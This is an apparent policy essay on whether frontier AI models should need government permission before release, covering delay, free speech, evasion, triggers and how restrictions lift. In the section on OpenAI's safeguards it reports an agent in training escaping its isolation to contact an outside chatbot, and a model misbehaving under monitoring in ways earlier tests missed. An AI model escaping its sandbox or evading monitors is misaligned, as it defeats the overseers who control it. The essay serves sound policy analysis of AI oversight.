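A short hold on a particular AI model is preferable to a permanent licensing system when both would give the same protection, because officials can lift a hold in a day, while a law may outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

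## What does requiring permission cost?

Critics of licensing worry that the law would outlast its purpose. They also expect it to delay releases, reduce the number of competitors, invite political favouritism and limit speech, and they think dangerous models would still arrive from abroad. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, makes nearly all of these objections in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He wrote it before Executive Order 14409, after a White House adviser suggested that developers might have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do.

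### Delay

Castro argues that developers work in cycles of months while federal reviews take much longer. He cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which needs five to nine years to review a new aircraft. That would make no sense for AI. Anthropic released three versions of Fable and Mythos within five months, and at that pace about two dozen newer versions would come out during a five-year review. But the executive order allows only 30 days, and OpenAI waited just 12 for GPT-5.6.

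Even a few weeks of delay can be expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's complaint that every week of delay shortens the brief period in which developers earn back a model's cost, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Ball also predicted that the government's approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Both developers could release widely again within weeks, so the prediction was never tested. Ball has an interest in the question, since he later joined OpenAI, a move he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

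His argument is weaker if every developer has to wait. A model stops being very profitable when a rival releases something as good, so if all rivals wait 30 days, each model comes out a month later and also goes out of date a month later. The profitable period shrinks only if some competitors don't wait, and American developers have competitors that wouldn't. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open-source and Chinese competitors, which give their models away, only a few months behind. If a developer has five months before a free foreign model catches up, a 30-day wait uses up a fifth of that time.

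Delay also keeps models from people who might find their faults. Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, said in an article carried by the advocacy group Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would keep outside experts from the models for longer. A government could respond by requiring permission for internal use too, or by giving independent researchers early access.

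The most urgent complaint comes from computer security specialists, nearly 150 of whom signed an open letter against the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive research. However, the signatories called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access*. If other models do the work nearly as well, defenders lost less by switching to them during the recall, which lasted nearly three weeks for Fable 5.

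Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time is a bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairs. On this view, defenders need the better model first, and delaying public release can help them if they are on the early-access list. Many were not on Anthropic's list for Mythos in April. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that security start-ups and allied governments looked through it and found only a limited selection of American companies.

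The slowest part of a licensing system may be writing its rules. Mark and Scher describe the ordinary American procedure, in which the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex. After the agency responds to the comments, the budget office can take up to 90 more days to review the final version. If the office uses all its time, the reviews and comment period take seven months to a year, not counting drafting. The licensing tests could be several model generations old before they applied to anyone. Congress can exempt an agency from much of this procedure, and agencies can already skip public comment in some emergencies.

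### Small developers and favoured customers

A licence takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that checks before release are expensive and that established developers such as Anthropic can afford them more easily. If approval cost $20 million a year, it would take up 2% of a $1 billion annual budget but 40% of a $50 million one.

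The usual remedy is to exempt companies below a cut-off, such as the revenue test in the state laws or the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Either would exempt the small company in the example, even after cheaper computing lets it build a model like the one a large company needed permission for. This may be acceptable for hacking skills, because defenders will have had time to prepare since the large company's model appeared. It is harder to accept for help with biological weapons, because a second source of help could be as dangerous as the first.

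There is little evidence on how licensing affects entry into frontier AI. Chinese regulators have accepted hundreds of services, so the country's approval system has not limited the market to a few firms, but outsiders do not know how many applicants gave up. In the United States, the cost of training a frontier model is probably a much bigger barrier than any licence proposed so far.

Limited releases can also distort competition among customers. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over Fable 5, said every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. A plaintiff has reason to exaggerate, but a start-up could plausibly lose business to an approved competitor that had a better model for several months. Ball fears more broadly that frontier AI will go first to companies and institutions that are already powerful.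 Short previews with published conditions for joining would reduce both problems.

### Favouritism and punishment

Castro thinks that once a company needs the government's permission, technical decisions inevitably become political. Critics on the left agree. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could demand concessions in return for approval, and points to China, where the government can veto both AI products and the content they produce.

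These examples are hypothetical for the United States, but a federal court has found that the government punished an AI developer for its opinions. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War (formerly Defense), gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

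The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) notes that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions. The officials first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, then backed away from it. Their remaining reason was a lack of "trust", based on the company's criticism of the department in the press. The judge found that the officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

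All this happened without a licensing system, so declining to create one would not remove the danger. Castro argues that the dispute would have gone very differently if officials could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. He is probably right that a licensing requirement would have strengthened the threat, but a formal refusal of a licence would also have been easier to challenge than the informal pressure officials put on OpenAI in June.

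The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar comparison, although it dislikes both systems. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) calls current practice "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that under a system set up by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits written into the law. In October he argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on officials are as urgent as limits on developers.

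Secret terms make it hard to check for abuse. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a post in the newsletter speechmap, describes the filters on the restored Fable 5 as the first limit on a frontier model's speech that a developer had negotiated with the government. The filter Anthropic described was aimed at hacking, which is very different from political censorship, but nobody outside the talks can tell what else officials asked for.

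### Would safeguards prevent abuse?

Even some supporters of a power to block models want limits on it. Amodei, quoted by Rozenshtein, calls for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The main proposals for limits would each prevent a different problem.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Changing the test for a company officials dislike | Officials interpret vague criteria as they please |
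| A deadline | Punishing a company by never deciding | Officials refuse on the last day |
| Written reasons | Hiding a grudge or a lack of evidence | The important evidence is classified |
| Court review | Keeping an unlawful refusal in force | The ruling comes after the model is out of date |

Anthropic's case shows why the speed of court review matters. The final ruling came six months after the first sanctions, and a developer may replace a model twice in that time. According to EFF, a digital rights group, a preliminary injunction protected the company in the meantime by temporarily blocking the sanctions. Judges would find it harder to grant such an order against a refusal to permit a model's release, because they could not get published weights back if they later decided the refusal had been lawful.

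The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict models only temporarily, and would add a chance for Congress to override a restriction. Congress is unlikely to vote within weeks, so the time limit is probably more useful. Legislators may have to settle these details soon. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies.

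### Does free-speech law allow model licensing?

Castro compares AI models to software, publishing and speech, and the United States has long rejected requiring government approval for publications. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and the First Amendment makes most of them unlawful. EFF argues that "code is speech", a principle it helped establish in the 1990s by challenging export controls on encryption software. It accepts, however, that real dangers may justify limited rules.

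In one of those cases, an academic named Bernstein objected to needing a licence for an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that the program was speech. On Mark and Scher's narrow reading, the courts protected Snuffle because researchers used it to exchange ideas, and the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that only machines read. They think a model's weights are more like object code, since people don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one.

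Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about California's SB 1047, also rejects the idea that a model's answers are normally anyone's expression. It compares a safety rule that keeps a model off the market to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. A law against models that criticise the government would still be unconstitutional. Another Lawfare article takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.

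Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think a careful licensing law could pass even this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a charity from teaching conflict resolution to terrorist groups, and did not require proof that an attack was near. Preventing help with biological weapons looks like a similar interest. Judges may be less convinced by the danger of losing control of a model, which is more speculative.

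If courts treat releasing a model as speech, a licensing law may need to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to a court, and make the government justify any refusal. That last requirement would reverse the main feature of a permission-first regime, which is that the developer must justify release. The developer would win when there was little evidence about its model, and the licence would work more like a requirement to notify the government, which could then block the release.

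Courts may not require these protections if the rules apply regardless of what the speech says. The Cato Institute recommends such rules, limited to a list of catastrophic harms. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights are speech but advises building in free-speech protections anyway. Including them is sensible for a government that wants its law to survive in court, though it should expect to refuse fewer doubtful models as a result.

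A licensing system would also need a new statute. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models under current law.

### Can developers and users get around a licence?

In 1979 a court stopped an American magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An American licensing requirement for AI models could fail in much the same way, because other countries will keep producing them.

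A developer that sells access to its model could not escape the licence by moving abroad, because Congress could apply it to any service offered to Americans, as China does with services offered to its own public. Open weights are much harder to control, since anyone can download them from a foreign website. Castro therefore expects licensing to burden American companies but do little to reduce access to advanced models.

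How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign models are. Schneier on Security puts the gap at a few months, while Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes open models roughly catching up within a few quarters. The gap can be smaller for particular skills. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese model due to become downloadable led one of the hardest coding benchmarks. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

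A licence may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but the delay can still be useful. If free foreign models catch up after six months, defenders would have their protections ready in time in roughly 60% of cases under the baseline figures in Commey's model, compared with 18% for a 30-day head start. Six months might be too short to prepare much against a new pathogen.

Foreign developers may also rely partly on American releases for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek do this with American models. If so, holding back an American model also slows some of its imitators, and they gain less from the delay than Castro assumes. People disagree about how much of foreign developers' progress comes from distillation.

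Badly chosen rules can make evasion easier. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that American export controls exempt published weights, so a developer can avoid the controls by giving its model away. The White House framework also excludes open models. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to notice and stop abuse. A rule that drives users from hosted models to downloaded ones removes that supervision.

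### Slower innovation and no more safety?

The evidence differs for the two claims in Castro's title. He is right that requiring permission slows innovation somewhat, as it did with drugs. But delaying a model's public release by a few weeks does not stop its developer from using it in its own research. The damage would be much greater if officials had to approve every small update, or if investors could not tell what approval required. Castro correctly predicted that kind of uncertainty before the events of June.

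His claim that approval would not improve safety is much weaker. He argues that attackers can find similar models elsewhere, and that the deeper problem is old, insecure software. Repairing that software would help under either regime, but it would not protect against biological weapons. AEI adds that developers cannot eliminate false statements from their own models, so an official certificate gives at most a false sense of security. However, AEI accepts that certification can reduce some risks.

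Carpenter and Ezell give more serious reasons to doubt that drug-style approval fits AI, and reviewers did miss the weakness in Fable 5. But an imperfect test can still catch some dangerous models. Castro himself wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, which would make little sense if evaluations found nothing. He disagrees with supporters of licensing mainly about what should happen when a developer rejects a bad result. He relies on cooperation, and most developers have cooperated with testing. But by the government's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and if the company had published the weights, a forced recall would have come too late.

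### Costs of licensing and costs of bad design

Even an honest, well-staffed authority would delay safe models while it tested them, and would refuse some by mistake. It would have no control over weights published abroad. Some political risk is also unavoidable, because officials need discretion to deal with unforeseen dangers and can misuse that discretion.

Most of what critics objected to in 2026 came from the design of the American system. A law could replace secret criteria with published ones, set deadlines, allow appeals and open limited previews to more than a few chosen companies. It could also let developers make routine updates without asking for permission again.

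The burden on small developers depends partly on how the rules are designed. A cut-off can exempt them, but it leaves their models unchecked. A rule that allows a model's release once a deadline passes stops officials from stalling, but it can also let through a dangerous model that they had no time to test.

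## What should move a system from one regime to the other, and back?

A licensing law that suits this year's models may be too strict or too lax for next year's, and legislatures amend laws slowly. A government can prepare for this by writing triggers into the law. A good trigger fires while there is still time to act and is hard for developers to avoid. Most people who propose triggers explain how a permissionless regime would tighten, but few explain how it would loosen again.

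### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | Example | When it fires | How a developer could avoid it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in the US state laws | Before or during training | Train less and use more computation when the model runs | The developer and the data centre's owner |
| Developer size | $1 billion a year spent on AI research (proposed) | Before training | Split the work between companies | Auditors and tax officials |
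| Measured capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Late in training or before release | Test less, or test badly | Mainly the developer |
| Incidents | Extra audits after a critical safety incident (draft bill) | After something goes wrong | Fail to look, or fail to report | The developer, sometimes the victim |
| Scale of use | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release | Sell through other companies | The developer, and outsiders roughly |
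| Release of weights | Lighter EU duties for most open models | At release | Publish from abroad | Everyone |
| Society's defences | OpenAI's "defender's window" (no rule yet) | When defences fall behind or catch up | Hard for any one developer | Nobody completely |

Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer has to obtain the computers before it can train the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends compute as a proxy for risk because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen the model. He expects governments to raise the compute threshold over time so that it still covers only a few models.

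But compute is getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the operations a developer used to create artificial training data, or those lost when a training run crashed. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, nearly all of its computing might count. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could therefore cover different models because they count operations differently. A developer near the threshold would also have a reason to prefer whichever method kept it below.

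Thresholds based on cost can become outdated even faster. Winter and Bullock point to the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but R1 would still have been well below the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, since a legislature would have to pass a new bill to change it.

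Developer size changes more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would also cover a company that only "plans to spend" that much this year, so the rules can apply before the money is spent. The draft Great American AI Act used revenue instead, covering developers that had revenue above $50 million and had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Spending is the better measure, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything.

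A capability trigger measures something much closer to the danger, but it gives developers an incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities. A law could remove most of that incentive by requiring the same tests of every developer above a compute or size threshold and treating a missing result as a bad one. Developers also need to know what the test requires, but the threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to consider security clearances for the staff who will deal with it.

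Incidents are stronger evidence than tests, but they come later. The draft Great American AI Act would have let officials order an extra audit after a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Including near misses lets officials act sooner, but it also makes the number of reports depend on how hard a developer looks. A rule that tightened after five reports, for example, would punish the companies with the best monitoring. The seriousness of an incident is therefore a better trigger than the number of reports.

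The more people use a model, the more people an ordinary fault could affect. When the European Commission considers whether to place a model under its strictest rules, it presumes a large impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A threshold like this is a reasonable trigger for faults that build up over months, but it would do little about a model that one person could use to make a weapon. A quarterly count of users would also be far too slow for a model like Fable 5, which reached an enormous number of people in three days.

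Anyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but by then it is too late to require permission. The trigger therefore has to be the plan to publish, which the developer would have to declare in advance. Existing rules, however, often reduce oversight when developers publish weights. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

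The danger from a model also depends on how well its possible victims can protect themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage over attackers. Nobody has turned this into a measure that regulators could use to decide when to change a rule. A regulator could measure how long hospitals take to install an urgent software fix, or what share of companies selling custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. But an average would be misleading, because attackers can choose the slowest hospital.

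### How many false alarms are worth it?

Any of these triggers will sometimes flag a safe model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags about 50 of the 990 safe ones. About one flagged model in seven is then dangerous. If holding a flagged model fully prevents the harm, the regulator holds about 58 models to prevent 8 disasters. This is worthwhile when one disaster does more than roughly seven times as much harm as holding one model.

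The regulator could also hold all 1,000 models. That would stop the two dangerous ones the test missed, but it would require 942 more holds. The extra holds are worthwhile only if a disaster does more than 471 times as much harm as a hold.

| Harm from one dangerous model, compared with the cost of one hold | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than about 7 times | No gate |
| About 7 to 471 times | Hold only flagged models |
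| More than 471 times | Hold every model for a full check |

If holding a model costs $50 million in lost sales and benefits to users, a $1 billion disaster costs 20 times as much, and holding only flagged models is best. A $100 billion disaster costs 2,000 times as much. A government worried about an engineered epidemic would therefore do better to check every model that could plausibly help cause one than to check only those that a test has flagged.

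These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the gate prevents only half the harm, every threshold in the table doubles. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, then only about one in 63 flagged models is dangerous, so a disaster would have to cost more than about 63 times as much as a hold to justify holding a flagged model.

Combining triggers reduces false alarms. Suppose a compute threshold first narrows the 1,000 models to 200, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. The same test would then flag about 17 models, about seven of them dangerous. The regulator would miss about three dangerous models instead of two, but it would hold 41 fewer models than with the test alone.

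Nobody knows how many real models are dangerous. But a regulator that examined every flagged model closely would soon learn how many it had flagged wrongly, and could adjust the test. To learn about dangerous models that the test missed, it would have to rely on incidents or fully examine a few unflagged models chosen at random.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI developers' own policies contain the most detailed capability triggers in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development,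 even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

The Critical trigger first fired in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. This trigger is cautious because doubt alone was enough to fire it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this finding and the Hugging Face break-in as signs of growing risk. The company paused some of its training for two weeks.

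On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) said its protections had been significantly strengthened.

The process took 27 days from the first announcement to the release, which is fast compared with any public regulator, and the protections may well have been good enough. But outsiders can't tell what evidence would have stopped the release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while Astra was subject to it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

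An incident on 20 September brought restrictions back. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward.

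In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system of internal permissions. A model moves from research to staff use to public release, and a safety review examines the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the release. The review before staff use is the most interesting for regulators, because the model then leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. No American law in force requires anyone's approval for that step.

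OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The committee seems to use its power sometimes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

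On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on shared limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post omits where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

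OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it early and compare it between models if they agree on which text to use. But as a trigger meant to catch dangerous abilities, it has much the same weakness as training compute, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

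### From notification to approval

A government could introduce a permission requirement in stages. In Belfield's version, developers would at first only have to notify the government before a frontier training run. As models become more capable, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment, such as a safety case for the run. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as happens with some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Release rules would develop similarly, with companies first sharing their own test results, then undergoing independent tests, and finally needing approval before release.

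Belfield would also tie access to chips to compliance, so that a company that refused oversight couldn't assemble enough of them for a frontier training run. To find undeclared runs, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

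The early stages are useful even if the later ones never come, because officials learn which companies are training large models and how well their risk assessments predict problems. The weak point is the move between stages, which Belfield links to growing capability and risk. Developers and officials could argue for years about whether these have grown enough. A law could instead require risk assessments once any developer reports a model at a defined capability level, and approval once independent testers confirm that the model has reached it.

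### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock agree that governments should gather information first, but they put more weight on preparation than on a planned sequence of rules. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do; that governments will have to oversee them to some degree; and that building the capacity to do this well takes years.

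They would therefore hold off on heavy rules but spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a measure with only a 5% chance of helping. The preparations include company reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and a reserve of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Little of this would burden developers. For example, under one abandoned US reporting rule, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department an email every few months.

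For later rules, Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" commitments, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. But they say the time for stronger regulation is when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, which is a judgment rather than an observable condition. People who disagree about whether Fable 5 was dangerous would also disagree about whether that time had come.

One objection to the strategy is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers, partly because of how the administration had treated Anthropic.

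But an agency that found a dangerous model would still need the legal power to hold it, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They also warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily once it became alarmed. Less than two months after they published the essay, the government recalled Fable 5 with a tool meant for exports, which fits that warning well. The recall also suggests that preparation should include at least one narrow power to hold a model, usable only once a defined trigger is met.

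### How a gate should open again

The simplest way to loosen a rule is to give it an expiry date. The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked some state AI laws, but the block would have ended automatically after three years. A licensing requirement could expire in the same way unless legislators renewed it. But Congress passes so few laws that a useful requirement might lapse because legislators never found time to vote on it. A better rule might let the regulator extend the requirement for a year at a time, but only if it published evidence that the danger remained.

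Another option is to approve a model automatically if the regulator misses its deadline, but this is safe only if the regulator has enough staff. If five developers each released new versions at Anthropic's recent pace of three in five months, the regulator would receive an average of three a month. If the release dates were independent, it would receive four or more in about a third of months. An office staffed only for the average would then let some models through unchecked. Automatic approval is easier to defend for hosted models than for published weights.

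The regulator can also save time by giving a lighter review to models that are no more capable than one it has already approved. But as American medical device regulation shows, a long chain of similar products can carry an old fault forward. Small improvements also compound, so if each version may score up to 5% higher than the last, the fifteenth could score about twice as high as the original. The developer should therefore have to compare each new version with the last model that had a full review, not with its immediate predecessor.

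Even a true match in capability doesn't guarantee equal safety. The new model may have weaker safeguards, and it may be more dangerous in combination with something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons working alongside a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A review of either model alone could miss the danger.

Gates that respond to an incident should open once the developer has repaired the fault. OpenAI gave an internal example in July 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company had paused staff access to a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions,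 and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Passing such a test is a sensible condition for limited access, but it can't show whether the model will fail in new ways.

The strongest reason to remove a permission requirement is that society no longer needs it. For a model that is good at hacking, the regulator could let selected defenders use it to find security flaws in hospitals, banks and water systems, then lift the requirement once most of those organisations had installed the fixes. The regulator should base this condition on the slowest important group, such as small hospitals, because the overall rate of installation could be high while they remained exposed.

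A permission requirement also loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable foreign model. The law could require a review within days of such a release. If the regulator was holding back the domestic model because it could help with hacking, it would usually have little reason to continue. If the concern was biological weapons, it might still have a reason, since the foreign model could lack some of the domestic model's knowledge.

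### Why tightening needs a higher threshold than loosening

A regulator that tightened and loosened the rules at the same level of measured danger would keep changing them whenever its estimate moved slightly. Suppose a type of model has a steady 10% chance of causing serious harm, and the regulator makes a new estimate each quarter that is typically off by about two percentage points in either direction. If the threshold is 10%, the estimate will fall on each side half the time, so the rules will change in about half of all quarters.

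Suppose instead that the rules tighten when the estimate rises above 10% and loosen only when it falls below 6%. Once the tighter rules are in place, an estimate will fall below 6% by chance only about once in 44 quarters, or 11 years. Developers can then plan their releases, and the regulator doesn't have to dismiss examiners and rehire them a few months later. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider when changing regimes costs more.

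Because of the gap between the two thresholds, some gates will last too long. If the true danger fell to 8%, a gate would stay in place for about another year and a half on average. When the danger is between the thresholds, the rules depend on history, so two countries facing the same danger could reasonably have different regimes.

For harms that are hard to reverse, the regulator can lower both thresholds so that it acts before the danger is large. It might tighten the rules at 1% and loosen them at 0.5%, which keeps a gap between the two. For these harms, a single alarming and well-supported result should be enough to tighten the rules, because the next result may come too late, while the regulator could require several reassuring results in a row before loosening them.

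If the European Commission decides that a model poses systemic risk, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The wait prevents constant appeals, but some models remain at the frontier for less than six months.

### Who should pull the trigger?

Developers usually see the evidence first but lose money when they act on it. A president can act within hours but can also punish a company for its opinions. Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept but may take years to act. It therefore makes sense for legislators to choose the triggers and for a regulator with published criteria to decide whether one has been met. A trigger that requires no judgment, such as a plan to publish the weights of a model above a certain size, should take effect automatically.

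The regulator should not depend on developers alone for warnings. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the compute threshold. In the United States, outside assessors might be able to do something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside. A law could require such assessors to tell the regulator directly when a model crosses a threshold.

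Employees may notice a problem even sooner. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law, as is quite possible under a permissionless regime. California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees whose job includes managing them. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model had escaped its test environment might not be covered.

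Someone also has to keep the triggers up to date. The draft Great American AI Act would have required yearly recommendations on its definitions, starting in 2028, and authorized the Commerce Secretary to write detailed rules. Recommendations have no effect if officials ignore them, so the law could require the Secretary to accept each one or publish reasons for refusing.

If nobody acts to change the regime, the existing one continues. In China, peer-to-peer lending kept growing for nearly five years between the first official warning and the main rules. A law can prevent this by specifying what happens when people fail to act. If a developer misses the deadline for submitting its test results, the regulator could treat the model as flagged. If the regulator misses its own deadline, the developer could release a hosted model to a limited number of users but would still have to keep the weights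 private.

Developers can abandon voluntary thresholds, and competition gives them a reason to. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Winter and Bullock point out that a group of companies has no legal power over a member that breaks its promise. California's law makes a developer's published limits binding, but the developer can raise them before the next release.
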